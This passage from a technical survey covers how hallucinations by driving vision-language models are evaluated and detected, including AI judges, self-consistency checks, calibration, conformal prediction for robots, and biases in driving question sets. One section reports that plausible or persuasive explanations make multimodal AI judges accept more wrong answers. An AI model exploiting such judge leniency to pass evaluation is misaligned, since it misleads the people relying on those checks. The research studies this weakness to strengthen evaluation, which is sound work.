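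How well an AI judge recognises a false description depends partly on its prompt. *DriveLM* (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023), a question set built on nuScenes and the simulator CARLA, uses an older score called SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in two texts, and adds a grade from ChatGPT-3.5. The judge receives the correct answer and the model's answer, and must return a number out of 100, "accurate to single digits like 62, 78, 41". The prompt includes no image and no rubric setting out what earns or loses points, so the judge has no guidance on whether "there is no pedestrian on the crossing ahead" deserves 0 for the reversed meaning or 88 for the matching words.

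Marcu and colleagues tried GPT-4 as a judge, prompting it to act as a "compassionate but fair" grader of students and to reward partly correct answers. In one case, a model correctly identified the traffic lights but got their colours wrong. GPT-4 gave it credit for the lights and also wrote that it had "accurately stated" the colour. Partial credit makes sense for students, but detecting a traffic light may be of no use to a car that gets the colour wrong.

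Manalu and colleagues' rubric is much stricter. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, has to decide whether an answer captures the same event as the reference, including its cause and timing. It must reject an answer that omits a major road user or blames the wrong one, and it may ignore small differences in wording or object type. The verdict is yes or no. They compared judges with people on a sample of 100 responses, using Cohen's kappa:

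κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.96 and Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.85. A panel of several language models reached only 0.54, so adding judges doesn't always help. DeepSeek-V3's scores varied little when the grading was repeated five times, with a standard deviation below one percentage point.

A "no" under this rubric can mean that the model invented a truck, missed a real one or gave a vague answer. The resulting accuracy is therefore a useful measure of understanding, but it isn't a hallucination rate. To measure hallucination, the judge would also have to label the kind of error.

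### LingoQA's trained judge

GPT-4 took between 13 and 50 minutes to grade one model on LingoQA, too slow for frequent use during training. Marcu and colleagues therefore trained a small text classifier, Lingo-Judge, which grades a model in about 10 seconds. It receives the question, a human answer and the model's answer, but not the video, and returns the probability that the model's answer is correct. Each question has two human answers, so the classifier is run with each and the higher probability is kept. The researchers trained it on answers from early models that people had marked as right or wrong, and kept adding cases that it had misclassified.

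Lingo-Judge classified 95% of held-out answers correctly, against 91% for GPT-4. The researchers also used the metrics to score 15 models and two groups of people. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.95 for Lingo-Judge, 0.94 for GPT-4, 0.85 for CIDEr and 0.84 for BLEU. BLEU does better here than the crossing example would suggest, partly because the human groups far outscored every model on every measure, so even a crude score puts them at the top. Another reason is that a correlation between averages can be high even when many individual answers are misjudged.

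The agreement was also weaker for models whose answers differed in style from the training data.

| Model answering | Human rating | Lingo-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| LingoQA's own model | 57.1% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4V, told to be concise | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| LLaVA, with no such instruction | 28.3% | 41.8% |
| Fuyu | 17.7% | 45.4% |

People rated Fuyu well below LLaVA, but Lingo-Judge ranked it higher. Marcu and colleagues attribute the error to Fuyu's long, incorrect answers, which Lingo-Judge tends to overrate. These models are from 2023, but newer models also write long answers, so their Lingo-Judge scores need a new comparison with human ratings. Lingo-Judge's developers also trained it on LingoQA's own evaluation questions and don't expect it to work well on new questions.

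One of Lingo-Judge's mistakes was to accept a hallucination. The question was whether any vehicle had stopped at the zebra crossing, and the reference answer was "There is no zebra crossing." A model answered that no vehicles had stopped at the zebra crossing, which assumes a crossing that doesn't exist. Lingo-Judge gave this answer a 93% chance of being correct.

### Judges that receive the image

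A judge that works only from text needs a complete reference. If the reference mentions the pedestrian and the model adds "with a cyclist behind her", the judge can't determine whether the cyclist was in the scene or invented. Giving the judge the image should solve this, and if the judge reliably uses the image, no reference is needed.

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 multimodal judges, including models from the GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 and Qwen3-VL families. The judges received an image, a question and an answer, but no reference, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The main set had 96 wrong and 84 correct answers about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke hallucinations; none concerned driving. The experimenters kept each image, question and answer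 the same and changed only the attached explanation.

| Explanation attached | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Adding a plain justification to wrong answers lowered the rate at which AI judges rejected them by 12.7 percentage points, and adding step-by-step reasoning lowered it by 13.8. Arguments based on 41 persuasion techniques, including threats and flattery, did not lower the rate more than ordinary explanations did. On the hallucination questions, a plain justification lowered the rate by 20.9 points, from 50.9% to 30.0%.

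The judges became more lenient towards all answers. Cai and colleagues separated leniency from the ability to tell right from wrong with two quantities from signal detection theory. If W is the share of wrong answers rejected, C is the share of correct answers rejected, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

d′ = z(W) − z(C) measures discrimination, and

c = ½[z(W) + z(C)] measures strictness.

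Average strictness fell by 0.39 to 0.45, while discrimination showed no clear change. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the judges also stopped rejecting some correct answers. A developer who checked only accuracy would hardly notice that the judge was accepting more hallucinations.

Text of the same length with no specific content made the judges slightly stricter, so length alone doesn't explain the effect. Ignorance of the answer doesn't explain it either, because persuasive arguments still lowered the rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77% on a separate set of easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time. In another set of pictures, drawing a red box around the object named in the answer lowered the rejection of wrong answers further than the explanation alone did, even though the box was around the wrong object whenever the answer was wrong.

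The effect varied a lot between judges. Open-weight models lost about 20 points on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when explanations came with them, although explanations misled Luna on the set with the red boxes. Cai and colleagues ran the proprietary judges at their lowest reasoning settings, so the results may not hold at higher settings. The starting figure of 42.4% is low, but most of the wrong answers were a capable model's genuine mistakes, which are harder to spot than random errors.

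Driving models often give a claim about the scene together with a reason for it. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (Yu, Park and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding from the benchmark DriveBench that VLMs often give plausible answers with no basis in the image. A judge that scores more leniently when an answer sounds reasonable is badly suited to catching these answers.

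### Checking the judge

Some of these problems have fairly simple remedies, such as removing the explanation and having the judge assess the factual claim first. Cai and colleagues found that merging the answer and explanation into one response made the explanation's effect larger. When judges saw explanations, telling them to be conservative raised their rejection of wrong answers by about a quarter on average, but the change ranged from a gain of 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B to a loss of one point for InternVL3.5-8B. Access to the scene probably works best alongside a reference or object labels, because the judge can then compare the image with something besides the model's own account.

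Evaluators need to compare a judge's verdicts with human verdicts on the kind of answers it will grade, because a judge can be consistent and still wrong. In *LogiScope-VQA* (2026), a test of hazard recognition in industrial settings, a judge's verdicts were consistent more than 93% of the time over three runs and agreed with experts' more than 87% of the time. The remaining disagreements with experts may do little harm to a ranking if they affect all models equally, but they can distort it if they don't, as Fuyu's score shows. Cai and colleagues recommend reporting results for correct and incorrect answers separately, which would expose a judge that accepts nearly everything. Reversed pairs like the two sentences about the pedestrian make an easy first test, because the evaluator knows that the judge should reject the second sentence.

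## Can hallucination be detected without knowing the right answer?

Most of the scores described so far need labels or a reference answer, and a car on the road has neither. In their survey of decision-making models, Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a VLM that hallucinates people in front of a vehicle, causing a wrong control action. They argue that designers can never foresee every situation, so a system needs a way to detect hallucinations while running. Without the right answer, a detector has to rely on indirect signs of error, such as a model giving different descriptions of the same image.

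### How to score a detector

Researchers test detectors on labeled data but hide the labels from the detector. The detector gives each output a suspicion score and flags every output above a threshold. Recall is the share of hallucinated outputs that it flags, the false alarm rate is the share of non-hallucinated outputs that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged outputs that are hallucinated.

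A detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends heavily on how common hallucinations are. Suppose a detector flags 90% of descriptions that contain a hallucination and 10% of those that don't. If 10 descriptions in 1,000 contain one, it flags 9 of them along with 99 of the other 990, so only 8% of its flags are correct, and a car that braked at every flag would be unusable. If 500 in 1,000 contain one, 90% of the same detector's flags are correct.

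Lowering the threshold on a detector's suspicion score catches more hallucinations but raises more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises the detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Detection delay also matters, because a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres every second.

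### Asking the same model again

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, built a detector for text on the idea that a language model tends to repeat facts it has learned, while invented details tend to change from one answer to the next. It works as follows:

1. The model writes its main answer.
2. It answers the same prompt N more times, with more randomness so that the answers can differ.
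3. A language model judges whether each extra answer supports each sentence of the main one. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5.
4. The score of a sentence is the average of its N values.

Suppose a caption reports a pedestrian on the crossing and a cyclist beside the parked car. If all five extra captions support the pedestrian and only one supports the cyclist, the pedestrian scores 0 and the cyclist scores 4/5.

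Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 short biographies and used 20 extra answers to check each one. People found inaccuracies in 73% of the sentences. SelfCheckGPT detected these sentences with an area under the precision-recall curve of 93.4, compared with 73 for random flagging. The best method based on the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to its own words scored 87.5. The biographies averaged eight sentences, and each sentence was compared with each extra answer, so checking one biography took about 160 judgements on top of generating the 20 answers. Using four extra answers instead of 20 lowered the correlation with human ratings only from 0.78 to 0.76.

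Semantic entropy is a related method that looks at the spread of meanings across repeated answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced it, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested it more widely. The program first samples several answers to a question (ten in their main tests). A language model then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Finally, the program computes the entropy of the groups:

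SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the probability that an answer has meaning c. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, the share of answers in each group can replace them.

Suppose a model is asked ten times what is on the crossing. Six answers mean a pedestrian, three mean a cyclist and one means the crossing is empty. The entropy over meanings is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.90. If all ten answers mean a pedestrian, it is 0, even if each is worded differently. Entropy computed over exact wordings would then be at its maximum (ln 10, or 2.30), wrongly indicating high uncertainty about what is on the crossing.

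Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over wordings. The models came from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, now several generations old, and the questions were text-only, on subjects such as trivia, biology and arithmetic. Grouping caused some false alarms. In one case, the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups and flagged a correct answer. The same problem could easily occur in driving with answers such as "a vehicle" and "a white van".

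Both methods measure how much a model's answers vary, so they miss errors that the model repeats every time. If it mistakes a postbox for a pedestrian in every caption, both scores are zero. Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to wrong answers that vary arbitrarily, which they call confabulations, and say that their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong. This limit probably matters more for images than for biographies. When GPT-3 invents a date of birth, nothing in the prompt favours a particular date, but captions of the same street image are all based on the same blurred shape, which can lead to the same mistake each time.

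*BetterCheck* (Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) tested self-checking on 500 images from Waymo's public driving dataset. Each model captioned every image three times, then checked the sentences in each caption against the other two captions. LLaVA accepted 75% of its own wrong sentences and GPT-4o accepted 59%, although GPT-4o's figure is based on few cases because only 0.4% of its sentences were wrong. LLaVA's captions put fire hydrants and parking meters almost everywhere, and comparing captions is likely to miss an error that the model repeats so often.

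Self-checking also can't detect objects that the main caption leaves out, because there is no sentence to check. GPT-4o missed 22% of the road users it should have reported and LLaVA missed 44%, judged against Waymo's labels.

### A self-check that flagged almost everything

In 2026, Mahawatta Dona and colleagues ran a self-check on the same 1,000 Boston images used in their label-based experiment. LLaVA described each image five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each of the other four descriptions supported the first. The first description passed if its average consistency was above 0.5, so at least three of the other four had to support it.

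| | Passed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Description counted as correct | 57 | 633 |
| Description counted as hallucinated | 5 | 305 |

Mahawatta Dona and colleagues treat correct descriptions as the positive class, the reverse of the convention above. Their precision of 91.9% means 57 of the 62 descriptions that passed were correct, and their recall of 8.3% means only 57 of the 690 correct descriptions passed. Balanced accuracy, the average of this recall and the share of hallucinated descriptions flagged (98.4%), was 53%, compared with 50% for flagging every description. A second run gave almost the same results.

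In a car, this check would have raised an alarm on 938 of 1,000 images. An alarm carries almost no information, since 33% of flagged descriptions were hallucinated, compared with 31% of all descriptions. A pass is more useful, since 92% of descriptions that passed were correct, compared with 69% of all descriptions, but only 6% of images passed.

GPT-4o probably raised so many alarms because it compared whole descriptions, most of them lists of objects, whereas SelfCheckGPT compares single sentences. If LLaVA lists four cars the first time and five the next, the second list doesn't support the first. *BetterCheck* checked each sentence separately, and its check flagged only 9% to 11% of correct sentences but missed most errors.

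The paper defines a false positive as a hallucinated response that the check flagged as hallucinated, which would be a correct detection. The counts give the reported 98.4% only if the five false positives are hallucinated descriptions that passed the check, so the definition is almost certainly a mistake.

A bigger problem is that the table implies 690 of the 1,000 descriptions were correct, yet in the label-based experiment LLaVA's list matched the labels exactly on only 78 of the same images. The paper does not explain how the researchers decided which descriptions were correct for the self-check. Omissions may not have counted as errors. In *BetterCheck*, where people judged only whether each sentence was true, 71.9% of LLaVA's captions had no errors, which is close to the 69% here. But LLaVA invented 1,418 objects in the label-based experiment. If its descriptions in the self-check were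 similar, all of those objects would have to be in the other 310 images, an average of between four and five each. That could happen if LLaVA tended to list far too many cars, but it makes the explanation less certain.

The number of descriptions that were really correct could change how we judge the detector. If only 78 were, a check that passed 62 would be about as strict as it should be. Its recall could then be anywhere from 0%, if none of the 62 were among the 78, to 79%, if all of them were. The published counts don't show where in that range it falls.

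The delay is a problem under either reading. The models took about six seconds per response, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 83 metres. Even if the models generated all five descriptions in parallel and then made all four comparisons in parallel, the check would take about 12 seconds.

### Asking other models

A second model may not share the first one's habits. Long, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, pooled captions from three small VLMs and looked for the one closest to what the captions had in common. A program turns each caption into a vector of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning and stacks the vectors as the rows of a matrix M. It then uses singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main patterns in a matrix, to split M into two parts:

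M = R + E

R keeps just enough patterns to account for 95% of the variation, and E is the remainder. The length of a caption's row in E is its hallucination score. A caption that resembles the others fits the shared patterns and gets a low score, so the program selects the caption with the lowest score.

The test used 300 nuScenes images, which the researchers shrank to provoke more errors. GPT-4o labelled the hallucinations using the image and the dataset's annotations, and people then checked its labels.

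| Method | Selected captions without hallucination |
|---|---|
| One caption from one model | 71% to 80% |
| Ranking captions from one model | 73% to 81% |
| Debate between the three models | 79% to 82% |
| Ranking captions from all three models | 87% |

(The formula printed for this measure gives the share of hallucinated sentences in the selected caption, but the text and results clearly use the share of selected captions that have none.)

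Ranking captions from a single model helped by only one to seven percentage points, so much of the gain seems to come from combining different models. The full process took 0.84 seconds per scene, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 12 metres. Debate, in which the models revise their captions after reading one another's, took 1.7 to 2.6 seconds.

Long and colleagues acknowledge that neither ranking nor debate can correct an error that all the models share. Such errors could be common, since models often learn from similar data and all receive the same poor image. The method can also penalise the only correct caption. If nine captions overlook a distant pedestrian and one mentions her, the correct caption is the outlier. The method also ranks captions without applying a cutoff, so it always selects one, even when all ten are false.

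### When is a confidence figure useful?

Many models can report a probability for their own answer, which is much quicker than sampling ten more. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether these probabilities are accurate on average. An evaluator groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group b by its share of the n answers:

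ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

If a model gives 90% confidence to a group of answers and 60% of them are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy for that group is 30 points. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower values are better for both measures.

A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't mean that a model's confidence can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives every answer 50% confidence and is right half the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

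In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models with 10 billion parameters or fewer on DrivingVQA, a set of questions from French driving theory tests. DriveFusionQA, a model trained for driving questions, had the lowest ECE (13.5 points), but its AUROC of 0.49 was no better than guessing. Alpamayo 1.5 had the highest ECE (24.0 points) and the best AUROC, though only 0.57. The AUROC is based on a different signal from the ECE, an uncertainty score that also considers how much the relevant parts of the image contributed to the answer. All five models had Brier scores between 0.27 and 0.31, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every answer 50% confidence.

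Poor image quality can make a model's confidence even less reliable. On questions based on nuScenes, artificial glare reduced Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 42.1% to 29.5% and raised its calibration error (ECE) from 49.5 to 63.4 points. If all of the calibration error is overconfidence, the model's average confidence stayed at about 92%. Its uncertainty score also became worse at identifying errors, with AUROC falling from 0.67 to 0.60.

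### Robots that ask for help

Conformal prediction can turn even badly calibrated confidence into a rule with a known error rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, which makes a robot consult a person when its language-model planner is unsure. This is a form of abstention, which means declining to answer or act, or asking for help, when evidence is missing or the task is impossible.

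KnowNo's planner receives an instruction and a list of the objects in the scene. It writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The planner then assigns a probability to each.

Developers first collect calibration cases in which they know the right option. Each case's score is 1 minus the probability that the planner assigned to the right option. To set the threshold q for N cases and a target error rate ε, developers sort the scores in ascending order and take the one at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and a 10% target, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest score.

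In a new case, KnowNo keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks for help.

Suppose q is 0.72, so an option needs a probability of at least 0.28. The robot is told to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the planner gives 0.48 to the plastic bowl and 0.41 to the metal bowl, both meet the threshold and the robot asks which one the person meant. If the instruction mentions the plastic bowl and that bowl's probability rises to 0.85, only that option meets it and the robot goes ahead.

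The 10% target holds because the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases. When its score is ranked with the other 99, it is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the right option is kept. The planner's probabilities do not need to be accurate, but a worse planner leaves more options and asks for help more often. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options whatever they were, KnowNo still met an 85% target but asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM 2.

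Evaluators need to look together at coverage (how often the robot keeps the right option), set size (how many options it keeps on average) and help rate (how often it asks for help). Coverage alone is not enough, because a robot that always keeps all five options has perfect coverage but asks for help every time.

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo in PyBullet, a physics simulator, where a robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls around a table. Some instructions were vague about the object ("receptacle" for a bowl), the number ("a few blocks") or the position ("next to the green bowl"). The target was 85% success, with 200 trials for each kind of vagueness, and KnowNo stayed closer to it overall than any other method. One of the other methods, Simple Set, adds options from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a chosen level. On the vaguest instructions, KnowNo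 needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set at some success levels.

The researchers then used real robots, one sorting toy food by a person's preferences and one working in an office kitchen. They adjusted Simple Set to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans in simulation, so that they could directly compare how much help each method needed.

| Task and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Average set size | Help rate |
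|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% of steps |
| Food, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% of steps |
| Food, never asks | 41% | 38% | – | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | – | 0% |

Asking for help made a large difference, but the robots asked often. The food-sorting robot needed help at least once in 92% of its trials. In the kitchen, the plan was correct 87% of the time but the robot completed only 76% of tasks, because KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of step, not whether the arm carries it out successfully. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the objects in the planner's list exist. If the camera system reports a plastic bowl that isn't there, KnowNo can choose it with full confidence,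 so the method offers little protection against hallucinations that start in perception.

### Unclear requests and impossible ones

A robot can sensibly ask which bowl to use when there are two, but asking doesn't help if it can't do the task at all. In *CLARA*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2023) therefore tried to separate clear, ambiguous and infeasible requests. Their dataset, SaGC, pairs requests with a scene and a type of robot, because the right response depends on both. For "he looks tired, can you help him?", a cooking robot can make coffee, a massage robot should ask for details, and a cleaning robot should decline.

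SaGC contains 1,749 clear, 1,560 ambiguous and 1,917 infeasible requests. These add up to 5,226, but the paper gives a total of 5,222. GPT-3.5 generated most of them from 105 handwritten examples, and four people checked the results.

CLARA runs the planner 15 times, each time with different example tasks in the prompt and the objects in a different order, and measures how much the proposed actions differ in meaning. It treats a request as uncertain if the spread exceeds that of 80% of known clear requests, so it wrongly flags about a fifth of clear requests. For uncertain requests, it then asks the language model whether the robot can do the task. It labels the request ambiguous if the answer is "yes" and infeasible otherwise.

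The three models tested are now long out of date. With the best of them, InstructGPT, the spread separated clear requests from the rest with an AUROC of 0.87. Sorting requests into all three types was harder. Accuracy was 71% with InstructGPT, 56% with GPT-3.5 and 45% with a small LLaMA model, while always answering "infeasible" would have scored 37%.

Some of the detector's errors were themselves hallucinations. For example, a cleaning robot that could only clean and wipe received the request "Organize the desk". The language model answered that the robot could do it and proposed a command that did not exist, "robot.organize(desk)", so CLARA classified an impossible request as ambiguous.

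### Moving to a new kitchen or city

KnowNo's guarantee is an average over cases like those in the calibration data, so coverage can be 90% overall but much lower on difficult cases. Suppose 800 of 1,000 requests are clear, and KnowNo keeps the right option in 99% of them. If it keeps the right option in only 54% of the 200 ambiguous requests, overall coverage is still 90%.

The basic guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets developers might have collected. By the formula Ren and colleagues use, about one in a hundred sets of 99 cases would give a true coverage of 82% or less. They used 400 cases and a stricter threshold so that the target would hold for 99% of possible sets.

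More calibration data from the same place doesn't help when the robot moves somewhere new. In a new kitchen with unfamiliar appliances, the planner might give the right option a probability below the old threshold in 30% of cases. Coverage would then be 70%, and the method wouldn't detect the change. The robot might not ask for help more often, because a planner can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar appliance. Detectors trained on labelled mistakes have a similar weakness. Farquhar and colleagues found that one such detector got worse when it was trained on questions from one dataset and tested on questions from another.

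Recalibrating a household robot for each home takes fairly little work. Ren and colleagues labelled 400 cases for single-step tasks in about an hour and a half, and an owner or installer could do the same. Cars are harder to recalibrate. A car calibrated in Boston would meet left-hand traffic in Singapore, and conditions within a city change with the weather and time of day. Neighbouring video frames are also nearly identical, so 400 frames from one street provide far less evidence than 400 separate scenes. KnowNo handles related steps by treating a whole task as one case and scoring it by the step where the planner gave the right option the lowest probability. Doing this for a car would mean collecting hundreds of complete drives.

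The error target would also have to be far lower than 10%. The threshold formula gives a usable value only if (N + 1)ε is at least 1. An error rate of one in 10,000 would require at least 9,999 calibration cases, all from conditions like those the car will face.

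## Do driving question sets test whether a model has looked at the road?

Researchers usually test a driving VLM on a fixed set of questions about recorded scenes. The model can answer correctly by using the images, or by guessing from the wording of the question and what usually happens on roads, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two. For example, a model that always says "going straight" when asked what the car will do next can be right most of the time without using the images.

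### Where the questions and answers come from

Most driving question sets build on older collections of recordings. nuScenes has 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore, each about 20 seconds long. People drew three-dimensional boxes around the objects in two frames per second. BDD-X has about 7,000 American dashcam videos, and for each one people described what the car did and why.

*NuScenes-QA* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2023) takes its questions from the nuScenes boxes. A program turns each labelled frame into a graph of objects and their relative positions, fills in one of 66 question templates and reads the answer off the graph. A typical question is "What is the moving thing to the front left of the stopped bus?" Because the answers come from the boxes, a wrong "yes" to a question about whether an object exists means the model invented it, and a wrong "no" means the model missed it,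 as in POPE.

Automatic answers can be stricter than the scene deserves. "Front" means within 30 degrees of the car's direction of travel. A pedestrian 10 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to the left is therefore in front of the car, but half a metre further left she is to its "front left". (The printed formula for the angle uses an inverse cosine, which gives the same value on both sides, so the program must tell left from right in some other way.)

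DriveLM, by Sima and colleagues, relies more on human annotation. Its nuScenes part has 4,072 training frames and 799 validation frames, according to *SimpleLLM4AD* (2024). Some of the perception questions come from existing labels, while people wrote the answers about what road users will do next. Many questions identify an object by its camera and its position in the image, such as one asking for the "moving status" of an object near the middle of the rear view. Such a question can't test whether the model would have noticed the object on its own, because the wording reveals that something is there.

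For DRAMA, annotators watched short clips from Tokyo, marked the object that posed the main risk to the driver and explained why. NuInstruct uses database queries to generate questions about nuScenes videos, including questions about risk.

| Set | Size | Source of the labels | What the questions or labels cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 1,000 scenes | Boxes drawn by people | Type, position and state of objects |
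| BDD-X | About 7,000 videos | Descriptions by people | What the car does and why |
| NuScenes-QA | 459,941 questions on 34,149 frames | Computed from nuScenes boxes | Existence, number, type, state, comparison |
| DriveLM (nuScenes part) | 4,871 frames | Existing labels and people | Perception, prediction, planning, behaviour |
| DRAMA | About 17,800 clips | Boxes and descriptions by people | The main hazard and the reason for it |
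| NuInstruct | About 91,000 questions | Computed from nuScenes labels | 17 tasks, from perception to planning |

Four of the six sets in the table use the same 1,000 nuScenes scenes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sets would be. Every set built on the nuScenes labels also inherits their faults. The labels leave out some distant people, as an earlier section described. They can also mark an object as highly visible when nobody could make it out in the image, and a model that correctly answers that it can't see the object is then marked wrong.

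The scenes and labels have also been public for years. In a 2025 competition with questions based on nuScenes, Yu and colleagues used each question's scene identifier to look up the labels and wrote them into the prompt. Together with prompts tailored to each type of question, this raised the overall score of Qwen2.5-VL-32B from 52.8 to 67.4, although adding the object labels and drawn boxes to an otherwise similar prompt accounted for only 1.3 points. A model whose training data included nuScenes could have some of the same advantage, and outsiders can seldom check because few developers publish that data.

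### The answer that is usually right

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports that "going straight" is the answer to about 78.6% of DriveLM's multiple-choice questions about what the car will do next.

Suppose there are 1,000 such questions, each with four options. A model that always answers "going straight" gets 786 right. A model that examines the images and is right 75% of the time, whichever option is correct, gets 750. Accuracy therefore ranks the model that ignores the images higher. Balanced accuracy avoids this by calculating accuracy separately for each correct answer and averaging the four results. The first model then scores 25%, because it gets 100% for straight driving and 0% for each of the other three answers, while the second still scores 75%.

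Training on imbalanced data makes the problem worse, because a model can lower its training error by learning the most common answer. When Xie and colleagues gave DriveLM's own model blank images, it defaulted to the majority choice. BDD-X has a similar imbalance, with "stop" and "going ahead" making up most of the car's actions.

DriveBench uses 200 moments from DriveLM's training data, chosen so that the answers were more evenly spread. It leaves out questions that need several frames to answer, such as whether a car is turning. It favors questions that GPT-4o could interpret, on the reasoning that the image must then contain enough visual clues, but it also includes some that people could answer and GPT-4o could not.

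This selection has drawbacks. GPT-4o is one of the models tested, so its scores may be inflated, and DriveLM's own model had probably trained on the same 200 moments. On planning questions, the DriveLM model's answers resembled the reference wording far more closely than GPT-4o's did (ROUGE-L of 53.1 against 6.5). It still scored 46.8 without images, so it had evidently learned the style of DriveLM's answers.

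The rebalancing was also incomplete. LLaVA-1.5 apparently answered "going ahead" to every multiple-choice perception question and scored 50%, so about half of the correct answers were still "going ahead". Xie and colleagues compare models with the 33% expected from guessing among three options, but 50% is the fairer baseline.

### DriveBench with and without images

DriveBench contains 19,200 frames, which matches 200 moments seen by six cameras in 16 versions. One version is clean. The other 15 have artificial faults:

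- **Weather and light:** brightness, darkness, snow, fog and rain.
- **Objects on the lens:** water splashes and obstructions.
- **Sensor faults:** failed cameras, lost frames and distorted colours.
- **Motion:** blur from sideways movement or zooming.
- **Transmission:** random bit errors, reduced colours and heavy video compression.

In a seventeenth setting, the images are completely black and only the text of the question is informative. The benchmark has 20,498 question-answer pairs, of which 1,261 belong to the clean set. (The listed parts of the corrupted set add up to 19,273 rather than the printed 19,237, so the true total may be 20,534.)

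The 12 models were GPT-4o, LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes, LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL2, Phi-3, Phi-3.5, Oryx, Qwen2-VL in two sizes, and two models trained for driving (DriveLM-Agent and Dolphins). All have newer successors or competitors. GPT-3.5 graded the answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives GPT-4o's scores and the average over all 12 models.

| Task | GPT-4o: clean | Corrupted | No image | All 12: clean | Corrupted | No image |
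|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 35.4 | 35.3 | 36.5 | 24.3 | 23.6 | 23.0 |
| Prediction | 51.3 | 49.9 | 49.1 | 40.7 | 37.8 | 24.4 |
| Planning | 75.8 | 75.4 | 73.2 | 51.9 | 52.2 | 47.4 |
| Behaviour | 45.4 | 44.3 | 50.0 | 38.6 | 37.0 | 29.6 |

GPT-4o scored about as well with black images as with clean ones, and it scored higher with black images on behaviour. The best planning score in the test is therefore almost no evidence of whether the model used its cameras. The grading is partly responsible, because the judge didn't see the images and gave points for clear writing as well as correctness. In one perception example, Qwen2-VL-72B scored 75 out of 100 both with and without the image.

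The other models don't all fit this pattern. Prediction scores fell by an average of 16 points without images, although there were only 61 prediction questions. InternVL2's score rose from 45.5 to 48.9, while Qwen2-VL-72B's fell from 49.4 to 5.6. The 5.6 looks more like the result of refusing to answer than of guessing badly. If so, Qwen2-VL-72B responded sensibly but got one of the worst scores, while InternVL2 scored higher by predicting what road users it couldn't see would do.

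Scoring by multiple-choice accuracy keeps a well-written explanation from affecting the score. Each task had 200 questions, and people answered a small sample of them, drawn from 15 of the 200 moments.

| Who answers | Perception, clean | Perception, no image | Behaviour, clean | Behaviour, no image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | – | 69.5% | – |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% | 25.5% | 24.0% |
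| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% | 30.0% | 23.0% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% | 36.5% | 40.0% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% | 26.5% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% | 33.5% | 24.0% |
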